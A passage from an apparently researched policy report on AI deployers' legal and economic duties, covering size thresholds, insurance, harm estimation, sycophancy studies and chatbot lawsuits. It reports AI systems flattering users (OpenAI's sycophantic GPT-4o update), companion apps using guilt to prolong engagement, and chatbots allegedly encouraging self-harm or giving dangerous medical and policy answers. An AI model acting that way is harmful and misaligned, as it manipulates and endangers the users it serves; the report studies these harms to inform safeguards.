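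Lawsuits give a firm the least reason to be careful when it has few assets, as many small firms do. This is a reason to rely more on duties set in advance for such firms. Exempting them removes those duties and leaves users with a claim that the firm can't pay. Shavell lists direct safety regulation among the remedies, but warns that its value depends on whether the regulator can devise good rules.

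### The fiftieth employee

Colorado's 2024 Act, which never took effect, would have exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from needing a risk-management programme, an impact assessment or website notices about their AI systems, according to the National Law Review. To qualify, according to the consulting firm Buck, a deployer had to use the system as intended, make impact assessments available to the public, and not train the system on its own data. A small firm could thus have relied on the developer's assessment as long as it hadn't changed the system in ways that would make the assessment unreliable.

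The exemption was narrower than its headcount rule suggests, because small deployers still owed a duty of reasonable care and had to offer notices, corrections and appeals. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the 2026 replacement has no exemption for small businesses. But it also abolished the programmes and assessments for everyone, so a letting agent with 40 employees owes roughly what it would have owed before, while a company with 400 gained much more. Small firms may still get some leeway from the "commercially reasonable" limit on human review.

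A firm that grew from 49 to 50 employees under the 2024 Act would have taken on all the extra duties at once. If they cost $60,000 a year, hiring the fiftieth employee would have cost $60,000 a year on top of the salary. France has had such a threshold for decades. Between 1995 and 2007, French firms with 50 or more employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses this threshold to estimate what the duties cost.

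Normally the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, but in French tax data from those years, too many firms have just under 50 employees and too few have slightly more. Beyond this gap the smooth pattern returns, but at a lower level. Garicano and colleagues infer from these distortions that the duties cost larger firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would. They estimate the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lose the most, while small firms gain because they avoid the duties and can hire workers more cheaply.

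But many of the firms with 49 employees may have had more. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) recalculated firms' sizes from payroll records, which employers can't easily manipulate, and the excess of firms at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that declared fewer employees than they had rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Whether a firm had a works council depended on the number it declared, which is usually the only public figure trade unions can check. The share of firms with a council jumped from around 25% to 60% once that number passed 49.

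If firms lied about their size instead of staying small, the threshold harmed growth less than the 3.4% estimate suggests, but more workers went without the protection the law promised them. In a related working paper, Askenazy and Breda (2022) find only limited effects on firms' performance and growth potential. Both explanations are reasons for caution about a headcount rule in AI law, because a deployer could also stay below 50 employees by hiring contractors. The French estimate is a poor guide to how much such a rule would cost, though, since running a works council has little in common with writing an impact assessment.

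### Relief in the European Union

The July 2026 amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds a second size class, small mid-caps, so that obligations change less abruptly as a firm grows. The first class, small and medium-sized enterprises, covers firms with fewer than 250 staff and either no more than €50 million in turnover or no more than €43 million on the balance sheet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the limits for small mid-caps as fewer than 750 employees and either €150 million in turnover or €129 million on the balance sheet.

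Providers in both classes may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and the outside bodies that check high-risk systems must accept it. Both classes may also scale their quality management to their size. Small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies may simplify it further, which previously only the very smallest firms could do. Both classes get priority access to the EU's planned regulatory sandbox, where firms can test systems under supervision. The fixed-cost argument justifies this kind of relief, which reduces paperwork without letting a small firm sell a more dangerous product.

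Deployers get much less. The European Parliament and Council left Article 26 unchanged, so a shop with 60 employees that uses a high-risk recruitment tool will have the same oversight, monitoring and log-keeping duties as a multinational. The main concession to small deployers is a lower maximum fine. For most breaches, the maximum for a large firm is €15 million or 3% of its turnover, whichever is higher. For firms in the two smaller classes, it is whichever is lower, so a shop with a turnover of €8 million could be fined at most €240,000.

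### Counting staff, revenue or users

| Rule | Where the line falls | What changes there |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 (never applied) | 50 full-time employees | Smaller deployers skip the risk programme, impact assessment and website notices |
| Colorado, from 2027 | None | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | 250 and 750 staff, with financial limits | Smaller providers get simpler paperwork; smaller firms get lower maximum fines |
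| FTC Safeguards Rule | 5,000 consumers | Firms with information on fewer people skip the written risk assessment, regular penetration tests, written incident plan and annual report to the board |
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Larger platforms and search engines must assess and reduce risks to society and pay for yearly audits |
| California SB 53, on frontier AI | $500 million in yearly revenue | Larger frontier developers must publish a safety framework |
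| California SB 1119, on children's chatbots | $500 million in yearly revenue | Smaller operators have until 2032 for their first audit |

Headcount is a poor guide to how much harm a chatbot can do, though it is convenient because firms already report it. The companion app's owner would have qualified for Colorado's exemption if its chatbot had made consequential decisions. Under New York's SHIELD Act, the firm counts as a small business on headcount alone, even though it holds 2 million people's private conversations.

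Revenue is a better measure of what a firm can afford, but it is a poor measure of danger when a product is free or new, since investors may fund an app with millions of users and no income. The revenue threshold for frontier developers in California's SB 53 has the same problem. A well-funded laboratory could train a very capable model before selling anything, without having to publish a safety framework. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, because the law imposes some duties on frontier developers of any size.

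The number of users is the measure closest to expected harm, because expected harm is partly calculated from it. The Digital Services Act reflects this by exempting platforms with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of up to €10 million from many duties, but not if they have enough users to count as very large. A platform with 12 employees and 50 million European users would therefore have the same duties as one with 12,000 employees and the same number of users.

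A law should count the people an AI system affects rather than its users. A landlord's screening tool may have two users, both employees, but affect 10,000 applicants. The level of the threshold also matters, because the companion app, with 2 million users, is far below 45 million but far above the 5,000 in the Safeguards Rule. A count also doesn't measure how badly each person might be hurt. A refund assistant with a million users may do less harm than a medication adviser with 5,000.

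A chatbot can also gain enough users to cross a threshold within days. Legislators could give its deployer a few months to complete the paperwork, but the crisis protocol should already be working when the new users arrive.

### Making compliance cheaper

Providers can spread a fixed cost over all their customers. If a crisis detector costs $300,000 to build and 1,000 deployers use it, each deployer's share is $300. Colorado's 2024 exemption applied the same principle to impact assessments. But every app that relies on the same detector will miss the same messages, and the detector's maker may never have tested it on users like a particular deployer's. Each deployer still has to check the detector and assign somebody to respond to its alerts.

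The law can encourage providers to offer such tools. Shavell discusses extending liability to parties that have their own money and some control over the firm that causes the harm. A provider that shared liability for the companion app's failures would have a reason to require the detector in its contract. It might also refuse to serve small firms it considered too risky, including some that are merely new.

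Auditors could divide their work in a similar way. If 20 companion apps use the same model and detector, an auditor could examine both once for $60,000, charge each app $3,000, and then examine each firm's own instructions, age checks and crisis staffing separately. Firms would save less if they had changed more of the shared system, because a detector that works well with one set of instructions may fail with another. They would also have to find an auditor, and ACT warns that the EU has too few bodies to handle the coming assessments of high-risk systems. Shared audits would reduce that workload.

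Later deadlines give small firms more time but, as ACT points out, don't reduce the eventual cost of compliance. They help most when something useful will happen in the meantime, such as the publication of a technical standard. California's SB 1119 delays only the audit for smaller operators, so the companion app would still have to meet the other duties towards children in 2027, as larger operators would. This is better than delaying the safeguards, although for three extra years no outsider would have to check whether they worked.

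Lower fines can, in practice, exempt small firms from their duties. If the companion app had a turnover of €4 million, its maximum fine under the EU's 3% limit would be €120,000. If regulators caught one offender in ten, the expected fine would be at most €12,000, and a firm that considered only money would ignore any duty that cost more than that. Very large fines would not solve the problem, because a firm with €1 million in assets has no more to fear from a fine of €15 million than from one of €1 million. An order to suspend the service would be a more credible threat, since it works even if the firm has no money.

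Compulsory insurance deals with the shortage of assets directly. In the earlier example, insurance against the full $20 million would cost the firm $400,000 a year at a fair price, because the yearly chance of harm is 2%. The firm wouldn't buy this voluntarily, since 95% of the cover would pay for losses it would never have to bear. But if the law requires the firm to be insured, and the insurer halves the premium for firms with the $100,000 safeguard, adopting the safeguard would cut the firm's premium by $200,000, and the insurance would also pay its victims.

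*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that this works when insurers can observe how careful a firm is. If they can't, the premium stays the same whatever the firm does, and the firm may become less careful because it no longer risks its own money. An insurer can check whether the companion app has an age check and staff on duty at night. It would be harder to tell whether those staff read the alerts properly, though the insurer could send test messages. The insurer would also struggle to set a fair premium for a product with no record of losses.

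The law could instead require every deployer to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell finds that such a rule can keep out firms whose products are worth more than the harm they cause, and that the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm. Compulsory insurance can also keep out such firms, because a start-up must pay the premium before it has earned anything. Partly for this reason, Shavell finds that the best insurance requirement may be less than full cover. At the same 2% risk, $5 million of cover for the companion app would cost $100,000 a year. The safeguard would then save the firm only $50,000 in premiums, half the safeguard's cost, so the law would still have to require the safeguard.

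## Harms without an attacker, and whether threat-based reasoning fits them

An insurer covering the companion app in Deployment B must estimate how likely the app is to hurt somebody. For the theft of transcripts, the insurer can look at how often thieves have broken into similar firms. It is much less clear what the insurer should count when a user slowly stops seeing his friends, because there is no attack and no particular day on which the harm occurs.

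Security planners often choose how much protection to provide based on how capable, motivated and frequent they expect attackers to be. Under this threat-proportional reasoning, a bank prepares for professional criminals and a school mostly for bored pupils. Frontier AI developers reason similarly when they assign models to risk tiers based on what the worst user could do with them.

The objection to using threat-based reasoning for AI deployers is that much of the harm has no attacker. Nobody is trying to cause flattery, false advice, dependence or reinforced delusions, so a deployer that plans only for attackers will do nothing about them. Its chatbot may resist every jailbreak (a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards) and still hurt users who never try one. The harm can build up over months of conversations that each look harmless. Its causes are disputed, since a lonely user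 might have withdrawn from his friends anyway. It also comes from the warmth and agreement that users value, so a deployer can't block it without taking some of that away.

### Intent and the threat rate

The Hand formula doesn't depend on intent, so it applies to a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice just as it did to a leaking barge. Negligence law had more difficulty with harms caused by attackers, as the dispute over UPMC's stolen staff data showed. Threat-proportional reasoning is therefore incomplete, because some harms have no attacker, but reasoning from expected harm still covers them.

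The Gordon–Loeb model's fixed threat probability, t, suits accidents better than attacks, even though the model seems more closely tied to attackers. Thieves may respond to a stronger defence, as Ebel and Mitra assume, but a customer who misreads a refund policy doesn't change his behaviour to defeat a new filter. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) draws a related distinction between safety and security. Safety work can stop, at least until conditions change, when society tolerates the remaining risk, whereas security work against an attacker who adapts has no such stopping point.

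A fixed t is less realistic for dependence, because the deployer influences how much people use its product. It can send notifications at midnight or make the chatbot sound hurt when a user leaves. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation, including appeals to guilt, when users said goodbye. These tactics significantly increased engagement. There is no outside attacker in such cases, but the app's owner has a commercial interest in prolonging the exposure. A deployer should therefore treat hours of use as partly under its control.

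### From one breach to a rate of harm

The objection is more successful against another part of the investment model. Gordon and Loeb assume a single breach with a single loss, which a firm can usually recognise and date once it has found it. For non-adversarial harm, the deployer must estimate a rate among the people exposed. Suppose N people use the app, a share r of them suffers a particular harm in a year, a share r₀ of similar people would have suffered it without the app, and each case costs ℓ. The yearly harm that the app causes is then

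N(r − r₀)ℓ

The difficult part is subtracting the cases that would have occurred without the app. Suppose 2.1% of the companion app's 2 million users become seriously depressed in a year, and 2.0% would have done so anyway. The app then caused 2,000 of the 42,000 cases. Blaming it for all of them overstates the harm by a factor of 21, while dismissing them all because lonely people are often depressed overlooks those 2,000 people. The difference could also be negative, if the app protects more users from depression than it harms.

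Once the deployer has an estimate, the economics works much as before. Suppose the app causes an average of 50 cents of harm per user per year, the first $100,000 spent on better design and testing halves that harm, and further spending reduces it according to Gordon and Loeb's first formula.

| Users | Expected harm a year | Best spending a year | Spending per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |
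| 2 million | $1 million | $216,000 | 11 cents |
| 20 million | $10 million | $900,000 | 4.5 cents |

The best amount of safeguarding rises with the number of people exposed, even when there are no attackers. For the smallest app, developing its own safeguard would cost more than the harm the safeguard would prevent, so it needs one it can share with other apps.

Doubt about whether the app causes the harm lowers the estimate but doesn't reduce it to zero. If the owner thinks there is a 40% chance that the app causes the 2,000 cases and a 60% chance that it causes none, the expected number is 800. That may justify changing the chatbot's instructions but not closing the app. The owner can also run an experiment to test whether the app is the cause, which is harder to do when the harm comes from thieves.

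### An update that passed its safety tests

OpenAI's experience supports the claim that tests against attackers can miss ordinary harm. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users and please them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

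OpenAI's safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, although the company also checked answers about suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction. The update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which the company thinks probably made the model more agreeable.

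OpenAI didn't say how many people the update harmed, so the episode is poor evidence of how large the danger is. But many people could have been exposed, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If an update reached them all and led one in 100,000 to make a ruinous decision, it would harm 5,000 people. Singhal notes that a systematic flaw in a model reaches every deployment at once unless something downstream catches it. A flaw in a popular model can therefore reach many people without anyone having to find each one, as an attacker usually must.

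The deployer is one of the few downstream parties that could catch such a flaw. It can keep a set of ordinary conversations, such as one in which a user says he will stop taking his medication, and rerun them whenever the provider changes the model. It can also correct some problems by changing the standing instructions it writes for the model. OpenAI tried this remedy first, before it fully withdrew its sycophantic update. OpenAI has since promised to treat sycophancy and similar behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

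### What experiments show about flattery and dependence

The experimental evidence is strongest for short-term effects on what people think and intend. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models told them they weren't at fault in 51% of cases.

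Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Those who got the sycophantic version rated their own conduct about 25% more favourably and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality. The effects hardly changed after the researchers controlled for personality and attitudes to AI, which is a reason to reduce flattery for all users, not only those the firm considers vulnerable. The experiment measured intentions, so it doesn't show how people later acted.

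Causation has been harder to establish in longer studies. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and MIT researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice styles, and to different kinds of conversation. At the end, people who had chatted for longer were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers allowed for differences at the start.

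But the participants chose how long to chat, so growing loneliness may have caused the heavier use. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could also explain the drop. The average participant used ChatGPT for just over five minutes a day, so the study is weak evidence about people who talk to a companion chatbot all night.

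In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user, for example by simulating emotion or claiming to have had personal experiences. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a version of the model every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 talked to it once and answered questions a month later.

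At first, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided relationships, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Yet participants were sadder when conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended, and this difference grew over the month. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their mental or social health. The lack of benefit is disappointing for a product meant to provide company, but it isn't evidence of serious harm.

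Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found a small harm. They assigned 1,364 Americans to use a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none, for three weeks. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, but didn't spend significantly less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned the satisfaction measure in advance, but only as an exploratory one, so the finding needs repeating.

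*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Few people would want to require a crisis protocol for word games, which suggests that a habit is not a harm in itself.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a much longer period. Its researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But 63% of the participants had dropped out by then. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but that can't rule out that unhappy people were the ones who kept using their companions.

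Together, the experiments indicate that design choices cause changes in judgement, attachment and satisfaction, and that these changes are small on average. None of the trials was large enough to measure rare outcomes such as psychosis or suicide, so they can't rule out severe harm to a few people.

The objection's last premise, that the harm comes from what users value, holds up best. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, appeal and attachment were both highest for moderately relationship-seeking versions, so no setting kept all the appeal without the attachment. A deployer must count lost enjoyment as part of the safeguard's burden, but it should measure enjoyment after several weeks, because the first conversation exaggerates it.

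### Wrong answers to ordinary questions

False advice is easier to measure than dependence, because researchers can check answers against the facts. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six chatbots on elections in ten American states. For each state, it asked 15 ordinary questions, such as how to vote by mail, and five leading questions based on false or misleading claims, in English and Spanish.

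| Result across the six chatbots | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions: accurate and complete answers | 71% | 55% |
| Ordinary questions: outdated or inaccurate answers | 12% | 18% |
| Misleading questions: answers that refuted the claim | 91% | 89% |

The remaining answers to ordinary questions were mostly correct but lacked something a voter might need. A deployer that tested only the misleading questions would have found almost no difference between the languages and missed a gap of 16 percentage points in accuracy on ordinary questions. The chatbots also ranked differently on the two tests. Gemini was the second most accurate on ordinary English questions, at 84%, but gave ambiguous answers to 18% of the misleading ones. DeepSeek gave ambiguous answers to no more than 4% of those, but answered only about 63% of ordinary questions accurately and completely.

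Small errors can harm voters. Five of the six chatbots told Arizonans that they had five business days after the election to fix a problem with their signature. The law had changed, and in 2026 they had five calendar days, so a voter who trusted the chatbot could have been two days late. The chatbots gave this outdated answer without anyone manipulating them.

The researchers chose states with complicated or recently changed rules and asked each question only once, so the rates are indicative and probably don't describe the whole country. They also reached five of the six chatbots through developer interfaces, which may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards of the consumer apps, so voters may have seen different answers. Deployers usually rent models through the same kind of interface. A firm that tries ChatGPT on a phone and then builds a product on the underlying model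 can't assume that the product has the same safeguards.

Error rates also vary with the questions and the scoring. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in a study by Forum AI, nearly 36% of answers about elections from four chatbots contained at least one factual error. A deployer therefore needs to test its chatbot on the questions its users ask.

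The harm from errors also depends on how many people act on them. If 100,000 people ask about voting, 12% get a misleading answer, and 5% of those act on it without checking, 600 people are at risk of losing their vote. The deployer can reduce the error rate and can also get more people to check, for example by linking every answer to the official page.

### Finding hazards before release

Engineers who build aircraft and medical devices have methods for harms that nobody intends. One is system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed. She regards safety as a property of the whole system, including the people in it, so an accident can happen even when every component works as intended. For the companion app, an analysis would have four steps:

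1. **Name the losses and hazards.** A loss might be a user's death. A hazard is a state that could lead to it, such as a user in crisis talking to the app while no person knows.
2. **Draw who controls what.** The provider trains the model, the deployer writes its instructions, the chatbot replies to the user, and staff respond to alerts. The diagram also shows what information returns to each of them.
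3. **Look for unsafe actions.** An action can be unsafe because it is missing, because it happens when it shouldn't, because it comes at the wrong time, or because it stops too soon or lasts too long. A crisis referral might never appear, might interrupt a novelist who is describing a fictional death, might arrive the next morning, or might end as soon as the user changes the subject.
4. **Find the causes.** Perhaps the detector misses slang, nobody works at night, or the provider has changed the model.

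STPA doesn't require a firm to assume an attacker or estimate a probability, so it suits a firm with no record of incidents. It would probably have exposed the weakness at Patco's bank, whose software produced risk scores that nobody read. A deployer can also include an attacker as a cause in the fourth step, and so examine harms with and without an attacker together.

The method lists dangers without showing how much to spend on each. It also works best when somebody can point to an unsafe action, but the chatbot's replies to a lonely user may each be harmless and become dangerous only as they accumulate. An analyst can list "the user has replaced most human contact with the app" as a hazard, but the firm then needs a way to detect it.

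Product-safety rules start from how people will use a product. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide that Singhal uses to define safety, designers must anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse, a category that the AI Act also uses. A ladder maker, for example, has to expect people to stand on the top step. Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, the safety of a consumer product likewise depends on its normal and reasonably foreseeable use and on who will use it, including children and older people. It is less clear whether a chatbot that runs only as an online service counts as a product under the regulation.

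The guide also ranks safeguards. A designer should first remove the hazard from the design, then add protective devices, and only then rely on warnings. For flattery, that would mean training or instructing the chatbot not to encourage a user's worst ideas, then adding session limits or human review, and finally displaying a notice. Many chatbot laws start with the notice because it is cheap and easy for an inspector to check. However, product-safety rules don't specify how much dependence society should tolerate, and engineers have far more experience testing the strength of ladders than judging how long a person's relationship with a chatbot should last.

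### Watching for harm after release

Drug regulators don't expect to find every danger before a medicine goes on sale. If a trial of n people finds no case of a side effect, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. So a trial of 3,000 people that finds none can't rule out a rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, 2,000 of the companion app's users would be affected.

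Regulators therefore collect reports from doctors and patients after a drug's release, look for unusual patterns, and can require further studies. Reports work well when the harm is distinctive. Doctors connected thalidomide with birth defects partly because the limb malformations it caused were otherwise rare. Reports work badly when a drug makes a common illness somewhat more common, because a doctor can't tell whether the drug caused a particular patient's illness. Merck's painkiller Vioxx was on sale for more than five years before the company withdrew it in 2004. In a trial of nearly 2,600 people, 46 of those taking Vioxx had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event, compared with 26 taking a placebo, and the difference emerged only after about 18 months.

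Delusions that repeat a chatbot's own phrases may be distinctive enough to detect from individual reports. Loneliness and depression, like heart attacks, are common and have many causes, so user reports will be a poor guide to how often an app causes them. The deployer has to compare how often they occur in different groups.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that AI developers have a duty to look for such patterns. Lange compares developers with fiduciaries, people such as trustees who must act in the interests of somebody who depends on their judgement. Developers control how an assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes. Users can't inspect these choices, and over months they come to rely on them. Lange argues that a developer who designs a product that presents itself as acting for the user has in effect undertaken to act for the user.

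A duty of care follows, and it includes a duty to look for the harm. A user who reads one exchange at a time can hardly notice a drift over several months, but a developer can see it in data from many users. In Lange's view, a developer that could detect the pattern and doesn't look is in breach even if it couldn't have prevented the harm. He recommends monitoring users in aggregate, setting thresholds that respond to gradual change, planning responses to warning signs, and having independent reviewers check the developer's decisions and its claims about cost. By "developer" he means whoever holds the relevant control, so the companion app's owner would share the duty for the monitoring and interventions it controls.

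This is a moral argument about institutions, and a court might well regard users as ordinary customers. But much of it follows from expected harm, even without the comparison to trustees. If a $20,000 survey could reveal a fault that harms 800 people a year, a reasonable deployer would run it. A duty to look for harm also corrects a bad incentive. Without it, a firm is safer not studying its users, because its findings may be used against it in court. Child-safety laws that apply only when an operator knows a user's age create a similar incentive.

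Lange acknowledges that the ability to detect harm also gives a developer power over users, because the developer has to observe them more closely. The deployer can limit the intrusion by asking a sample of volunteers a few questions instead of analysing everybody's messages. It could give a new version to a random half of the volunteers and compare the two halves after six months.

The number of volunteers the test needs depends on what it measures. The figures below assume an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.

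| Difference between the two versions | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Serious depression rises from 2.0% to 2.1% | 315,000 |
| Serious depression rises from 2.0% to 2.4% | 21,000 |
| Satisfaction with social contact falls by a fifth of a standard deviation | 400 |

The first row shows an effect of the size that caused 2,000 cases a year in the earlier example, and even an app with 2 million users could hardly recruit enough people to detect it. The last row shows an effect about the size that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Deployers should therefore monitor early signs, such as satisfaction with friends, and pool their results with other firms that use the same model. Early signs may not predict serious illness, so researchers would still need to follow some users for longer. The provider is the obvious party to organise this for small deployers, since it serves all of them.

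### Which safeguards scale with threat and which with exposure

Some safeguards should depend mainly on the threat from attackers, and others on the number of users. A companion app with 50 users, one of them a head of government, needs excellent protection for its transcripts, because a single conversation could be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. With so few users, it doesn't need staff to review crisis messages overnight, though it still needs a way to refer people to help. An app with 2 million ordinary users should have overnight reviewers even if no one ever tries to break in.

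| Safeguard | What it should scale with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak tests; protection of transcripts against theft | Threat | The need depends on what attackers could gain and how able they are |
| Tests for flattery and wrong answers | Exposure | Any ordinary conversation can cause the harm |
| Crisis staff; limits on use; monitoring in aggregate | Exposure | The need grows with the number of users, their hours of use and their vulnerability |
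| Age checks | Both | Many children may arrive by chance, and some will try to get past the check |
| Human approval of important actions | Both | A reviewer can stop an honest mistake or a fraud |
| Logs; the ability to restore an earlier version or suspend the service | Both | The deployer must find and stop the harm whatever its cause |

Safeguards in the last group still need separate tests for each kind of harm. A reviewer who is good at spotting forged receipts may approve a mistaken refund, and an age check that works on honest adults may fail against a determined 15-year-old.

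The two kinds of protection can also conflict. The companion app's owner can best protect transcripts from thieves by deleting them every night, but would then have much less material for detecting dependence. The owner could use software to count signs of trouble before deleting the transcripts, and keep only the totals. But if researchers later discovered a sign that the software hadn't counted, the owner couldn't check the old conversations for it.

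## Lawsuits over AI harm and the care expected of deployers

Families, customers, job applicants and state attorneys general have sued over AI systems in the past few years. Few cases have ended in a judgment. In most rulings, courts have decided only whether a claim may go ahead, assuming the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the rulings offer little guidance on how much care is enough. A deployer that keeps its transcripts may have to produce them in court, where they can be the best evidence of what a chatbot told someone.

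### From *Garcia* to the ChatGPT suits

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, and the conversations became romantic and sexual. He killed himself in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google. Her claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* included defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive trade practices. She alleged that the company had offered humanlike companions to teenagers without checking ages or filtering out sexual content.

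In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She held that the company owed a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the missing age checks, but not for claims about ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and several similar ones on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

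The firm's knowledge matters more in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone. They argue that a safer design already existed, because ChatGPT reliably refuses requests for copyrighted text. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, that he had thought about suicide before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use.

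In later suits, too, users had told the chatbot about their condition. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a man with bipolar disorder shared intense delusions with ChatGPT, which he says then encouraged him to attempt suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports parents' claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that brings such cases, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The group had already filed a dozen complaints in California, many of which now form one coordinated proceeding, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have reached a verdict in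 a chatbot-death case.

### An airline's chatbot and a hiring platform

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) did reach a decision, over a much smaller loss. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's web page said the opposite. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded him about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees.

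Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this. A California law in force since 2026 likewise bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. The tribunal also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Its decision binds no other court, but it suggests that the retailer using Deployment A, the returns assistant, can't rely on having a correct policy elsewhere on its site.

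In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued in 2023 over software that many employers use to screen applicants, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, as WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports. He had applied for more than 100 jobs, and one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that he could sue Workday as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of the work of rejecting candidates to its software. The following year she let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 nationwide.

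Nobody has yet proved that Workday's software discriminates, but the case has since grown. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that the company must also face claims under California law. According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, the judge called Workday's argument that the state's civil rights laws didn't apply "odd", since it would seem to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states.

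| Case | Age or distress | Safer design |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | The app attracted teenagers, and the company allegedly didn't check their ages | Age checks, content filters and a way to report problems |
| *Raine* | OpenAI's software had allegedly flagged hundreds of messages | Ending the conversation or alerting somebody |
| *Moffatt* | The customer was bereaved, but the ruling didn't depend on it | Making the chatbot's answers match the published policy |
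| *Mobley* | Applications may reveal age or disability indirectly | Screening that rejects fewer people from protected groups |

Mobley doesn't need to show that anyone knew his age or meant to discriminate if he can prove that the software had an unjustified effect on older applicants. An applicant who alleges racial bias can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory method that would have served it equally well. Under the federal age-discrimination law, however, an employer can defend its method as reasonable even if a less discriminatory one was available.

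### Product, service or speech

Whether a chatbot is a product affects what a plaintiff has to prove. She usually has to show negligence if it is a service, but if it is a product, she can also claim strict liability for a defective design. For that claim, the court examines the design instead of the firm's conduct, and in many American states she must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger.

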